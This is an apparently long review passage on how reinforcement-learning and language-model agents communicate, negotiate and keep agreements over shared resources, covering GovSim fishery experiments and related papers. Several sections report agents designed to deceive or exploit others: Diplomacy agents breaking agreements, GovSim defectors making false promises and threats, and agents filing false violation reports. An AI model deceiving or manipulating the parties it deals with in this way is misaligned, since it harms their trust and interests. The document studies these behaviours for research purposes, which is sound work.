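### Binding proposals and cheap talk

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues trained pairs of agents to divide a random collection of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own values for the items. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reached a randomly chosen limit of 4 to 10 turns without a deal, both got nothing. The researchers had first tried a fixed limit of 10 turns, but the first agent could then wait until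 its last turn and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

In some versions, the agents saw each other's proposals, which became binding once accepted. In others, they saw only strings of symbols and had to decide whether to accept a division without seeing it. The symbols were cheap talk, since an agent could signal one division and propose another. Selfish agents learned from their own reward, while prosocial agents learned from the sum of both rewards.

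| Channel | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 95 |
| Cheap talk only | 75 | 99 |
| Visible proposals only | 81–95 (middle half of results) | 93 |
| Both | 87 | 92 |

*Joint reward as a percentage of the maximum, from Cao and colleagues. Entries are averages except where stated.*

Selfish agents learned to compromise when they could see the proposals. Their final rewards were 18 to 24 percentage points below what they had first asked for, and each still got more than half of what the whole collection was worth to it. With cheap talk alone, they did no better than without a channel. They asked for everything on every turn, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. A classifier trained to guess the agents' private values from their messages was right 21 to 25 percent of the time for selfish pairs, barely above the 20 percent expected by chance. For prosocial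 pairs, it was right 81 percent of the time about the second agent, which had become the speaker, but only 26 percent of the time about the first.

Talk contributed little to the prosocial agents' success. A shared reward raised the joint result from 77 to 95 percent without any channel, and cheap talk added only four percentage points. A shared reward also removes the conflict of interest, so this result does not show that talk can resolve a social dilemma.

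Cao and colleagues also trained one agent against a community of ten, some of them prosocial. In one version, a selfish agent using visible proposals faced a community with only one prosocial member. Against that member, it got 81 percent of its maximum reward when it could not tell the members apart and 96 percent when it could. The selfish agent used this form of type recognition to exploit a cooperative partner. In the human experiments, type recognition helped because many people were willing to cooperate with others who would do the same.

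Cao and colleagues suspected that cheap talk failed partly because the agents had no memory of earlier games. An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly could punish that partner for saying one thing and proposing another.

### Rewards for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make messages useful by rewarding senders when their messages changed what others did. They used two grid games for five agents, in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. In Harvest, a common-pool resource game, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so stripping an area destroys it as a source of apples. In Cleanup, a public goods game, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent cannot collect apples while it is cleaning. Agents in both games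 can also give up 1 of their own reward to take 50 from another agent, so even agents without a message channel can punish each other.

The influence reward for agent k is

c_k = Σ_{j≠k} D_KL[ p(a_j | m_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

m_k is the symbol agent k sent in the previous step, s_j is what agent j observes, and a_j is what agent j does. The first probability is how likely agent j is to take each action after receiving that symbol. The second averages this probability over all the symbols agent k might have sent, weighted by how likely it was to send each. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the sum runs over all the other agents. The message policy learns from αe + βc, where e is the agent's ordinary reward from the game and α and β are weights the designers choose.

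In the example of the two bays, suppose the sender uses both symbols equally often, and the receiver goes left 90 percent of the time after A and 10 percent of the time after B, so it goes left half the time overall. The sender's reward for either symbol is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the receiver ignores the symbols, the reward is zero.

The formula rewards the sender for influence whether or not its message is true. Jaques and colleagues argue that messages must still be useful to the receiver, because the receiver's harvesting policy learns only from the game's own reward and can ignore messages that don't help. They found that agents that responded more to messages also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But a receiver may benefit from listening on average even if the sender sometimes misleads it. Useful information also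 need not produce restraint, since a message that helps one agent find apples could lead it to strip the area sooner.

The experiments included versions of the influence reward with and without a message channel.

| Agents | Message channel | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learners | No | 89 | 485 |
| Some agents rewarded for influence through their actions | No | 190 | 1,073 |
| Agents rewarded for influence through messages | Yes | 166 | 951 |
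| Agents rewarded for influence, which they estimate by predicting others' actions | No | 392 | 588 |

*Total reward of the five agents at the end of training, from Jaques and colleagues.*

Even without a message channel, groups trained with the influence reward did better than standard learners. In Cleanup, both versions without a channel scored higher than the version with one. In Harvest, agents rewarded for influence through their actions scored higher than agents with a channel, but agents that estimated their influence by predicting others' actions scored much lower. Agents without a channel could still signal through movement. In one Cleanup run, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so others could infer from its movement that an apple was available.

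Jaques and colleagues ran further versions to separate the influence reward from other changes. Standard learners did somewhat better when they could see what the others were doing, even without a new reward. Training a larger network to predict other agents' actions also helped, even when the predictions did not affect the reward. Adding the influence reward produced further gains in both cases. Among groups with a message channel, those trained with the influence reward had higher totals for most of training than those with the same channel and network that learned to send messages only from the game's reward. The influence reward therefore made a difference, but this comparison does not measure how much of that difference depended on the content of the messages. Researchers could test this by replacing the messages with random symbols after training and checking whether harvests fall.

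These scores also somewhat overstate how well the agents typically performed. The researchers reported the best settings from a random search, with five runs for each. In Harvest, they excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. This was sensible, because a group with one fewer harvester can preserve the resource more easily, but it means the scores do not describe every group that trained.

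### Biases towards signalling and listening

Eccles and colleagues tried to help agents that ignore each other's messages because the messages contain nothing useful. They added two terms to the agents' training objectives. The signalling term encourages the sender to use a variety of symbols overall but to choose fairly consistently in any given situation. The listening term encourages the receiver to act differently after different messages. Each term gives the other agent a reason to start using the channel, although neither directly rewards a useful language. Ordinary learning can then improve the language that emerges.

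In the first task, each of two agents saw a different handwritten digit. The sender chose one of 20 symbols, and the receiver had to name the sum of the digits. Both received a reward of 1 if the answer was right. Without the added terms, none of the 50 runs beat the best average reward possible without communication, about 0.1. With the listening term, 88 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 98 percent with the signalling term and 100 percent with both.

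In the second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent could see treasure in a tunnel but not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search for it. With both terms, the share of runs that achieved useful communication rose from 28 to 94 percent, and the average reward from 12.5 to 15.1. Many of the languages remained crude. In a typical successful run, the sender reported only whether there was treasure in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the other three.

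The researchers tested whether the messages mattered by replacing them with a constant symbol associated with one tunnel. In that typical run, the receiver reached the tunnel after an average of 36 steps instead of 101. Such a test is necessary because a message can contain information that the receiver doesn't use. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes agents whose messages revealed their own next actions but had no effect on the other agents.

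Eccles and colleagues also tried an influence reward in both tasks and found no significant benefit. They suggest that a sender in the digit task can gain influence without making its message depend on the digit it sees. The influence reward may therefore work only in some environments, or only once receivers have begun to respond to messages.

Both tasks were fully cooperative. Eccles and colleagues warn that agents with conflicting interests could become easier to exploit if training pushes them to reveal information and respond to messages. Such agents are often right to learn to ignore a message.

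### How much conflict communication can survive

Cao and colleagues tested only purely selfish pairs of agents and pairs with identical interests. Noukhovitch and colleagues examined the cases in between in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021). In their game, the sender knows a target on a circle and sends a message, and the receiver chooses a point on the circle. Each agent wants that point as close as possible to its own target. The angle between the two targets measures the conflict, from 0 degrees, where the agents want the same thing, to 180 degrees, where any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

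A random guess is on average 90 degrees from either target. If the targets are 60 degrees apart, a receiver that hits its own target exactly lands only 60 degrees from the sender's, so the sender benefits from informing the receiver. If the targets are more than 90 degrees apart, the sender would do better with a receiver that guessed at random. In the experiments, communication decreased as the conflict grew and was negligible from about 120 degrees. Selfish learners can therefore learn to communicate with standard training methods if their interests overlap enough, as Crawford and Sobel's theory suggests.

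Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication from manipulation, in which the sender changes the receiver's behaviour to its own advantage at the receiver's expense. The influence formula measures only how much behaviour changes, so a high value could result from either.

They also returned to the negotiation game to find out why selfish agents had failed to use cheap talk there. The agent that had the advantage without talk learned to hide its proposal. When the researchers changed the rule for ending the game, selfish agents did learn to communicate. The failure that Cao and colleagues found was therefore partly a result of the game's design and does not show that selfish learners can never use cheap talk.

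*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise concludes that learned channels work well when agents have a common payoff and become less effective as their rewards diverge. It uses the game of Chicken to show that communication can achieve only so much unless the rewards change. Suppose two farmers each earn 6 if both maintain the dikes. If only one does, that farmer earns 2 and the other 7, and if neither does, both get nothing. The best outcome for the two together is 6 each, but each would then gain by leaving the work to the other. A trusted mediator could privately tell each farmer what to do, choosing at random in a way that gives neither a reason to disobey. The mediator can achieve an average of at most 5.25 each, compared with 4.67 if the farmers randomize independently.

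In a single round, selfish learners cannot invent a language that does better than such a mediator. In the single-season prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cannot produce any restraint, because a fisher told to hold back always gains by disobeying. Repeated play can make more restraint possible, but learners then have to work out how to respond to past breaches as well as what the symbols mean.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

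Agents can escape these limits if they can make agreements that change their rewards. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts that transfer reward between agents under stated conditions. One agent proposes a contract, and the others accept or reject it. If they accept, the transfers happen automatically. An agent can still overfish, but it loses reward if the contract penalizes overfishing.

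The two fishers in the single-season prisoner's dilemma show why this works. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who overfishes pays the other 5. A fisher who overfishes alone now earns 7 instead of 12, less than the 8 each earns if both hold back. If the partner overfishes, a fisher who holds back now earns 5 instead of nothing, more than the 4 from overfishing too. Holding back is therefore best whatever the partner does, so neither fisher needs to trust the other.

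In the Harvest version, an agent that takes an apple from a sparse area pays the others. The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents, and contracts generally increased the total reward. They also proved that, when agents can observe the whole state and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium of a standard kind gives the group the highest possible total reward.

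A high total can still be split very unequally. Without a contract, each fisher earns 4, so the proposer could demand a side payment that leaves the other with just over 4 and keep almost 12. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the set of possible contracts by hand, so the agents did not have to discover that taking apples from sparse areas was the problem. Identifying the problem is much of what human groups have to do when they talk. The contracts also require someone to observe harvests and enforce payments, so they resemble a quota with reliable fines more than an unenforced promise.

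Recent work on resource games uses learning to change the agents' incentives. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) looks for suitable rewards in a simplified version of Harvest, where two agents share a tree with 16 apples and can see the whole grid. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner to divide resources among neighbours in a network, who then choose for themselves whether to contribute some back or keep everything. Any improvement in these games would be evidence for better incentives or allocation rules, but would not show that the agents could have reached the same result by talking.

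### Punishing broken agreements in Diplomacy

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied agreements that agents can break. They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players can negotiate before each round, but they then move simultaneously and don't have to do what they agreed. The game has no shared stock to preserve, but players are tempted to make agreements and then break them.

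The researchers took agents that had learned to play without communication, kept their policies fixed, and added a procedure for proposing and accepting agreements. The agreements had set meanings, so the agents did not have to invent a language. The agents simulated what might happen under different agreements and looked for ones that benefited both sides. One procedure let two players agree not to attack each other, and another let them agree on their exact moves for the next round.

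When agreements were binding, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. Agreements not to attack helped less, raising the win rate by up to 56 percent. Both kinds of agent chose moves in the same way from the same underlying policy, so the advantage came from negotiating rather than better training. But the negotiators' ability to simulate the effects of an agreement was part of that advantage, and a message channel alone would not have provided it.

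The researchers then let some agents break their agreements. Even simple deviators won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements. When most of the other agents retaliated against any agent that broke an agreement, the simple deviators won less often than the honest agents. A deviator that adapted to this threat learned to break agreements very rarely, but still did slightly better than the agents that punished it.

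Punishment also disadvantaged the agents that carried it out. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers was not completely stable, because agents that kept learning could gain by changing their behaviour. Selfish users in the Indiana game had the same reason not to pay to fine others, but many people paid anyway. The Diplomacy agents punished breaches because the researchers had designed them to.

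## Language-model agents that negotiate harvest quotas

Much of the research on how language-model agents negotiate quotas uses GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

### How GovSim works

In the main scenario, five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. They have names such as John and Kate, but all five run on the same language model. Each month has four steps.

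1. Each agent reads the rules and its own memories, then privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tonnes.
2. The program removes the fish. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish at random, one unit at a time.
3. A "mayor" announces what each agent caught, and the agents hold a group chat. Each then notes anything from the conversation that it needs for its planning.
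4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again.

The simulation ends after 12 months or when the lake collapses. An agent earns 1,000 imaginary dollars for every tonne it catches, and its instructions are to optimize its income over many months. Nobody trains the agents on this income, so it affects them only through the text they read. In the basic game, they can scold one another but not impose fines.

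With a full lake, the sustainability threshold is 50 tonnes, or 10 per agent. Suppose the agents agree on 10 each, but one takes 20 in the first month. The total catch is then 60 tonnes, so the stock grows back to only 80 and the sustainable share falls to 8. If the group doesn't lower its quota and every agent takes 10 from then on, the stock drops to 60 and then to 20, and the agents empty the lake in the fourth month.

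The agents can repair the damage by taking 6 tonnes each for one month, which leaves 50 to grow back to 100. However, the agent that broke the agreement then has 26 tonnes after two months, compared with 20 if it had complied, while the others have 16 each. To remove the profit, the group would have to persuade that agent to take nothing for a month. The agents know which of them broke the agreement, unlike the participants in the Indiana experiments, who saw only the total.

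Restraint can be a Nash equilibrium in this game because the instructions never mention a last month. An agent that tried to take the whole lake while the others took 10 tonnes each would get about 60 tonnes once and nothing afterwards. If the others would respond to any breach by taking all the remaining fish, a selfish agent does best to comply as long as it values next month's catch at least 83 percent as much as this month's. But emptying the lake at once is also an equilibrium, since an agent that holds back while the others take everything saves no fish.

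### The first results

Piatti and colleagues report testing 15 models, although their tables list 16. Besides the fishery, they used two scenarios with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and in the other, factory owners share a river that each pallet of goods makes 1 percent dirtier. Each model played each scenario five times. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for all 12 months in eight of its 15 runs (53.3 percent).

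| Model | All runs | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All other models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Percentage of runs in which the resource lasted 12 months, from Piatti and colleagues.*

Seven of the models used up the resource in the first month of every run. The agents harvest before they first talk, so these failures provide no evidence about negotiation, only about how each model acts after reading the rules.

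A group can also preserve the resource but harvest too little. In the fishery, GPT-4-turbo agents caught an average of 109 tonnes each over the year, when 120 was sustainable, while GPT-4o agents caught only 71. In one conversation between GPT-4 agents, the group had just taken 49 tonnes, one less than the threshold, and an agent proposed a limit of 40. That would have reduced their catch by nine tonnes a month without leaving any more fish in the lake at the start of the next month, because the stock can't grow beyond 100 tonnes.

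The scenarios have identical incentives, so incentives can't explain the differences between them. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents need to account for only one quantity, fish, instead of both sheep and grass. The models' training data may also contain far more about overfishing than about the other two problems.

### What changed without conversation

To measure the effect of talk, Piatti and colleagues removed the chat for the four models that had succeeded in more than 10 percent of runs. Overuse, meant to be the share of harvests above the sustainable amount, rose by 22 percent according to the main results and 21 percent according to the introduction. Both numbers are apparently percentage points, since the average of the four models' published figures nearly doubled, from 23.6 to 45.0 percent.

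The effect on survival was much less clear.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 / 12.0 | 6.6 / 4.0 | 9.2 / 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 / 12.0 | 2.0 / 2.8 | 5.8 / 2.8 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 9.6 / 10.5 | 10.2 / 2.3 | 1.0 / 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 3.6 / 3.0 |

*Average months survived with talk / without talk, from Piatti and colleagues.*

Groups that could talk lasted longer than silent groups in five of the twelve comparisons, less time in five, and equally long in two. On average they survived one month longer, which was not statistically significant. Conversation can't have caused some of the differences. Claude-3 Opus groups that could talk ruined the river in the first month of every run, before they had talked, while the silent groups lasted almost four months. Chance or a difference in the instructions must explain that gap.

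The result for overuse depends on how the researchers measured it. The paper prints this formula:

o = Σ_i Σ_t 1[r_i(t) > f(t)] / (n × m)

In this formula, r_i(t) is agent i's catch in month t, n is the number of agents and m is the number of months the resource survived. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The paper defines f(t) as the whole group's sustainability threshold, which is half the stock. At most one agent can take more than half the stock in a month, so with five agents the formula could never give more than 20 percent. The published values go up to 79 percent, so the researchers must have compared each catch with an individual share of the threshold, such as 10 tonnes when the lake is full.

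Even this reading doesn't reproduce all the figures. In the fishery, the agents running on Llama-2-70B took exactly 20 tonnes each in the first month and emptied the lake. Every harvest was over the limit, so overuse should be 100 percent, but the published average is 59.72. Both this average and the published standard deviation fit if the five harvests were divided by eight recorded actions in three runs and by nine in the other two. The program most likely counted chat messages as actions.

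If so, removing the chat increases the overuse percentage even when harvests stay the same. This can't explain GPT-4o's rise from 0.35 to 31.67 percent in the fishery, because messages would have had to outnumber harvests by about 90 to one. But it could explain much of GPT-4-turbo's rise from 35 to 74 percent in the pasture, since its silent groups survived slightly longer than those that talked. Talk clearly reduced excessive harvests in some cases, but the average reduction of 21 or 22 points is probably too high.

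In the fishery, GPT-4o agents sustained the fish stock with or without conversation. The proportion of harvests above an equal share fell from about a third without conversation to almost none with it. When the agents couldn't talk, some must have taken less to compensate for those who took more. Conversation seems to have helped them divide the catch rather than preserve the stock, much as it made harvests more equal in the Indian villages where the forest was not in danger.

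Piatti and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo sort the messages into types. A human reader agreed with its more detailed labels for 72 of 100 messages. They report that negotiation made up 62 percent of the dialogue in their introduction, but 54 percent in their results section. Averaging the figures for each model and scenario gives 62 percent, so the lower figure may come from counting every message equally. By either figure, negotiation was the most common type, and hardly any messages were excuses or punishments. Overuse does not measure whether agents kept their agreements, because a group can agree on a quota below or above the sustainable share.

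### Poor forecasting or greed

Piatti and colleagues argue that most models failed because they did not foresee the long-term effects of their harvests, not because they were greedy. Some of their evidence comes from four skill tests of 150 problems each. The models had to predict next month's stock, choose a catch without group discussion, calculate the largest sustainable catch if everyone took the same amount, and calculate it again without being told to assume equal catches.

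Models that did better on the tests also kept the resource alive longer. Scores on the test where agents chose a catch alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models, compared with 69 to 82 percent for the other three tests. The 92 percent is less surprising because choosing a catch alone is almost exactly what agents do in the first month of the game. The other correlations could arise simply because more capable models are better at both arithmetic and planning.

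Llama-3-70B is a difficult case for the forecasting argument. In the fishery version, it calculated the largest sustainable catch correctly every time when the question mentioned equal catches, and in 76 percent of problems when it did not. But when the model had to choose its own catch, it stayed within the limit only 4 percent of the time and emptied the lake in the first month of every run. It evidently did not use the calculation when deciding how much to fish.

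The other main evidence is an experiment with universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The researchers added a statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which was 10 tonnes when the lake was full. On average, the statement extended survival by four months and raised each agent's total catch by 29 tonnes. In the fishery, Claude-3 Haiku, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B went from failing in every run to surviving in every run.

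An agent that knew the consequences and only wanted the most fish immediately would have ignored this statement, so the improvement is good evidence against short-sighted greed in those models. It doesn't show concern for the other agents, because the instructions already asked for a high long-run income, and leaving fish in the lake serves that goal as well.

However, the statement includes a number as well as a moral principle, and a model could treat the number as a recommended quota. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested the two separately and found that most of the improvement came from the number, and that prompts with explicit numerical guidance consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. The agents may therefore have followed a limit calculated for them without becoming any better at forecasting. Even with the number, Llama-3-70B agents used up the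 pasture in the first month.

Poor forecasting doesn't fully explain the collapses, because talking delayed them. GPT-4o calculated the sustainable share correctly in 93 percent of the pasture problems without being told to assume equal harvests. Yet its groups destroyed the pasture after an average of four months when they couldn't talk and 6.6 months when they could. The same model ran every agent, so they had little expertise to share. Conversation may have reminded them to do the calculation, or it may have given them a common quota and some reason to expect the others to keep to it.

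Piatti and colleagues' experiments do not separate these two effects. The researchers report results for talking agents with and without the limit, but not for agents that had the limit and could not talk. If these silent agents did as well as talking agents that had the limit, conversation would mainly help agents work out the limit. If they did worse, agreement itself would matter.

Better reasoning can replace at least some of the conversation. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed the chat from GovSim and compared two sets of instructions. When each agent predicted what the others would do and chose its best response, the group's total gain was 207. The total rose to 400 when each agent worked out from the shared situation whether the agents needed to divide the resource, and then took its own part. Sustainable harvesting under the original rules would yield 600.

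Copies of one model can coordinate without talking because they tend to reason alike and arrive at the same division of the harvest. People in a silent experiment and agents that run on different models can't rely on this. Results from GovSim groups of identical agents may therefore understate how much talk would help a mixed group.

### Replications and newer models

Later studies largely reproduced the original results but found that the gap between large and small models has narrowed. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) added Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computing power. Older models improved a lot when the prompt stated a limit, whereas newer ones coped better when they had to infer it.

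Silverio et al. likewise found that a distilled model with only 14 billion parameters could keep the resource from collapsing, so sustainable harvesting no longer requires the largest models. These results fit the idea that many early failures came from poor reasoning. They do not measure how much the newer models gain from talking, because better private decisions could explain the improvement.

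*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model. Large models could keep the fishery from collapsing with or without the universalization statement, while smaller ones failed without it. The study also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, using four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent in one version, and two DeepSeek agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents in another. The stronger model could lead the weaker one to adopt similar behaviour.

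In a group of different models, unlike a group of copies of one model, one agent may know something that another does not, so talk can spread a better plan. But the agents also saw one another's catches every month, so the weaker model could have copied those numbers without being persuaded by the chat. Repeating the experiment without the chat would show how much of the influence came from talk.

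Other recent studies change the game, which makes it hard to track progress with a single number. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the relationships between agents in groups of three and five. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), one agent has the right to take everything left in the shared pool, whereas all GovSim agents have the same rights. Agents could score low in such a game without having become worse at managing the original lake.

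High scores in GovSim also don't guarantee restraint in a different environment. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared people and language-model agents in a game with apples that grow back. People usually had apples left at the end, whether or not they could communicate, while the language-model agents tended to use them all up. In a longer version played only by people, communication made little difference to the state of the resource. Agreements may be easier to carry out in GovSim because agents harvest by stating a number and learn exactly what everyone took.

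### Proposing and voting instead of talking

In GovSim, agents are told how the fish reproduce, so a model may recall the solution to a familiar problem instead of learning how the resource works. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues presented a stricter test in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a paper at the 2026 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems. Their agents do not receive the payoff formula and have to infer the effects of fishing from what happens to themselves and others.

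In each round, an agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and its catch depends on both that effort and the size of the stock. It also has to consume a fixed amount, and starves if its savings run out. If R is the stock left after fishing, K the most the lake can hold and r the growth rate, the next round begins with

R + rR(1 − R/K)

The stock grows fastest when the lake is half full. A lake with room for 100 tonnes would add at most 5 tonnes per round in the researchers' harsh environment (r = 0.2) and 15 in their rich one (r = 0.6), compared with 50 in GovSim. The agents here have much less room for error, particularly since a run ends if the stock collapses from overfishing or if any agent starves from taking too little.

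Each agent proposes a short rule for the group, such as a harvest limit, and then votes on the proposals without holding a conversation. All agents see the winning rule before the next round. They can also learn from the results of more successful agents, and give up some of their own payoff to punish others. Voting requires only two language-model calls per agent per round, so it takes less compute than a long discussion and is easier to use with large groups.

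Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the limit and lasted significantly longer than groups running on any other model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups typically lasted about 30 rounds, whether their initial instructions were selfish or altruistic. In the harsh environment, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were the only two models that differed significantly from each other.

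For GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, the researchers also removed the voting, the learning from others, or both.

| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Vote on a rule | 27.1 |
| Vote on a rule and learn from others | about 23 |
| Learn from others | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

*Results from Gupta and colleagues. The second figure follows from what appears to be an overall average of 21.0, if all four versions had the same number of runs.*

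Voting on a common rule was associated with about 11 more rounds of survival than having neither feature. A group can therefore gain from choosing a rule even if nobody argues for it at length. The student experiment in Osnabrück, where the vote also showed participants what the others wanted, supported the same conclusion.

The result doesn't show that voting can replace conversation, because Gupta and colleagues did not test free discussion in the same game. It also doesn't show that agents will keep an unenforced agreement, because the agents could still punish one another, and a common rule may have worked partly by making it clear whom to punish.

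The benefit also depended on the model. With voting but no learning from others, GPT-4o groups survived an average of 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. In the full version of the game, GPT-4o agents hardly changed their proposed effort levels over time, while DeepSeek-R1 agents quickly adjusted theirs. When agents have to discover how much they can safely take, a group that agrees early on a poor limit needs to be willing to change it.

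## When agreements between language-model agents break down

Piatti and colleagues tested whether an agreement in GovSim, their shared-resource simulation, can survive the arrival of a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a quota. A fifth agent then joined. It had not seen their earlier conversations, and its instructions were to maximize its own profit without caring how the others fared.

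| | Ordinary groups | Groups with a greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average catch per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality (100 if all agents' total catches are the same) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

*Results from Piatti and colleagues across the fishery, pasture and pollution scenarios, with five runs of each.*

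With only 15 runs of each kind, the difference in survival could easily be due to chance, but the average catch also fell by almost half, which is harder to explain that way.

Part of the drop in equality occurs because the newcomer misses the first three months of fishing. If four agents take 12.5 tonnes each in those months and five agents then take 10 each for the rest of the year, they share equally every month, but the equality measure is still only 95. The newcomer's arrival also lowers everyone's sustainable share from 12.5 to 10 tonnes, so the group would have to renegotiate even with a considerate newcomer. Repeating the test with a newcomer that has the ordinary instructions would show how much of the damage comes from greed.

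Discussion sometimes led the newcomer to follow the group's norm. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, the others explained the norm, and it harvested less in the following months.

A group can also fail before anyone breaks an agreement. Its members may miscalculate how much they can safely take, or know the safe total but fail to agree on who should take less. These failures need different remedies. Fines won't help a group that has set its quota too high. A better forecast might, but it won't stop a newcomer who ignores the quota.

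### One agent that doesn't comply

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) made one agent uncooperative in GovSim groups of four, where all the agents could talk. Depending on the run, the uncooperative agent took more than its share, made false promises, threatened the others, rushed to harvest first, stockpiled for fear of a shortage, or punished others at a cost to itself.

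| Model | All agents cooperative | One agent uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

*Average months survived, from Kulshreshtha and colleagues. The last column averages over all six kinds of behaviour.*

Mistral-7B groups ruined the resource in the first month with or without a breach, so a breach can't explain their failure. Groups using either of the two GPT models preserved the resource until one agent stopped complying, so their failures involve that breach and how the other agents responded to it.

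The cooperative GPT groups took 10 tonnes per agent each month. If the lake had GovSim's usual capacity, four agents could have taken 12.5 tonnes each without shrinking the stock. One agent could therefore have taken 20 tonnes every month, as long as the other three stayed at 10. To destroy the lake, the uncooperative agent must have taken more than that, or the others must have increased their catches. The others could have made up for a catch of 30 tonnes by taking less than 7 each, but this would have rewarded the breach.

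In the fishery, GPT-4.1-mini groups collapsed fastest when the uncooperative agent openly took a lot or harvested early. They lasted longer when it made false promises, possibly because a deceptive agent has to restrain itself for a while to remain believable. The researchers designed these agents to misbehave, so the results show how vulnerable a group is to such an agent, not how often one would appear.

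### Reversing the breach

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports a similar collapse in a shared fishery. A single adversarial agent, such as a greedy outsider, reduced the fish stock to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure from the others. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 were partial exceptions, restraining the outsider somewhat through conversation alone.

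The researchers then let the agents return an offender's catch to the lake immediately by majority vote. This improved the results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, in tests repeated with eight random starting values (seeds). If the factor refers to survival time, a stock that would have lasted two or three rounds would last about 5 to 13. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later was less effective.

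An example using GovSim's rules suggests why speed matters. If four agents each take 10 tonnes from a full 100-tonne lake and an outsider takes 50, the remaining 10 tonnes grow back to only 20.

- If the group returns the 50 tonnes at once, 60 are left to regrow, and the lake is full again the next month.
- If it returns them a month later, the lake holds 70.
- If it only expels the outsider, the other four have 20 tonnes left and must stop fishing for three months to refill the lake.

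Returning the catch also benefits everyone who votes for it, and it avoids two problems with other punishments. The Indiana participants had to pay to fine someone, and in theory a group may be tempted to cancel a punishment that hurts all its members. But real fishers can't put dead fish back in a lake. The closest equivalent is delayed restitution, by lowering the offender's quota the next season.

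A vote also protects the resource only if most voters use it honestly. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied a simpler rule under which any report of a violation removed the accused agent. In one of their three settings, a fishery where agents could send public messages, agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports. The researchers got better results by tracking how reliable each agent's reports had been and increasing the penalty for repeated false ones.

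### Failing to agree on who gives way

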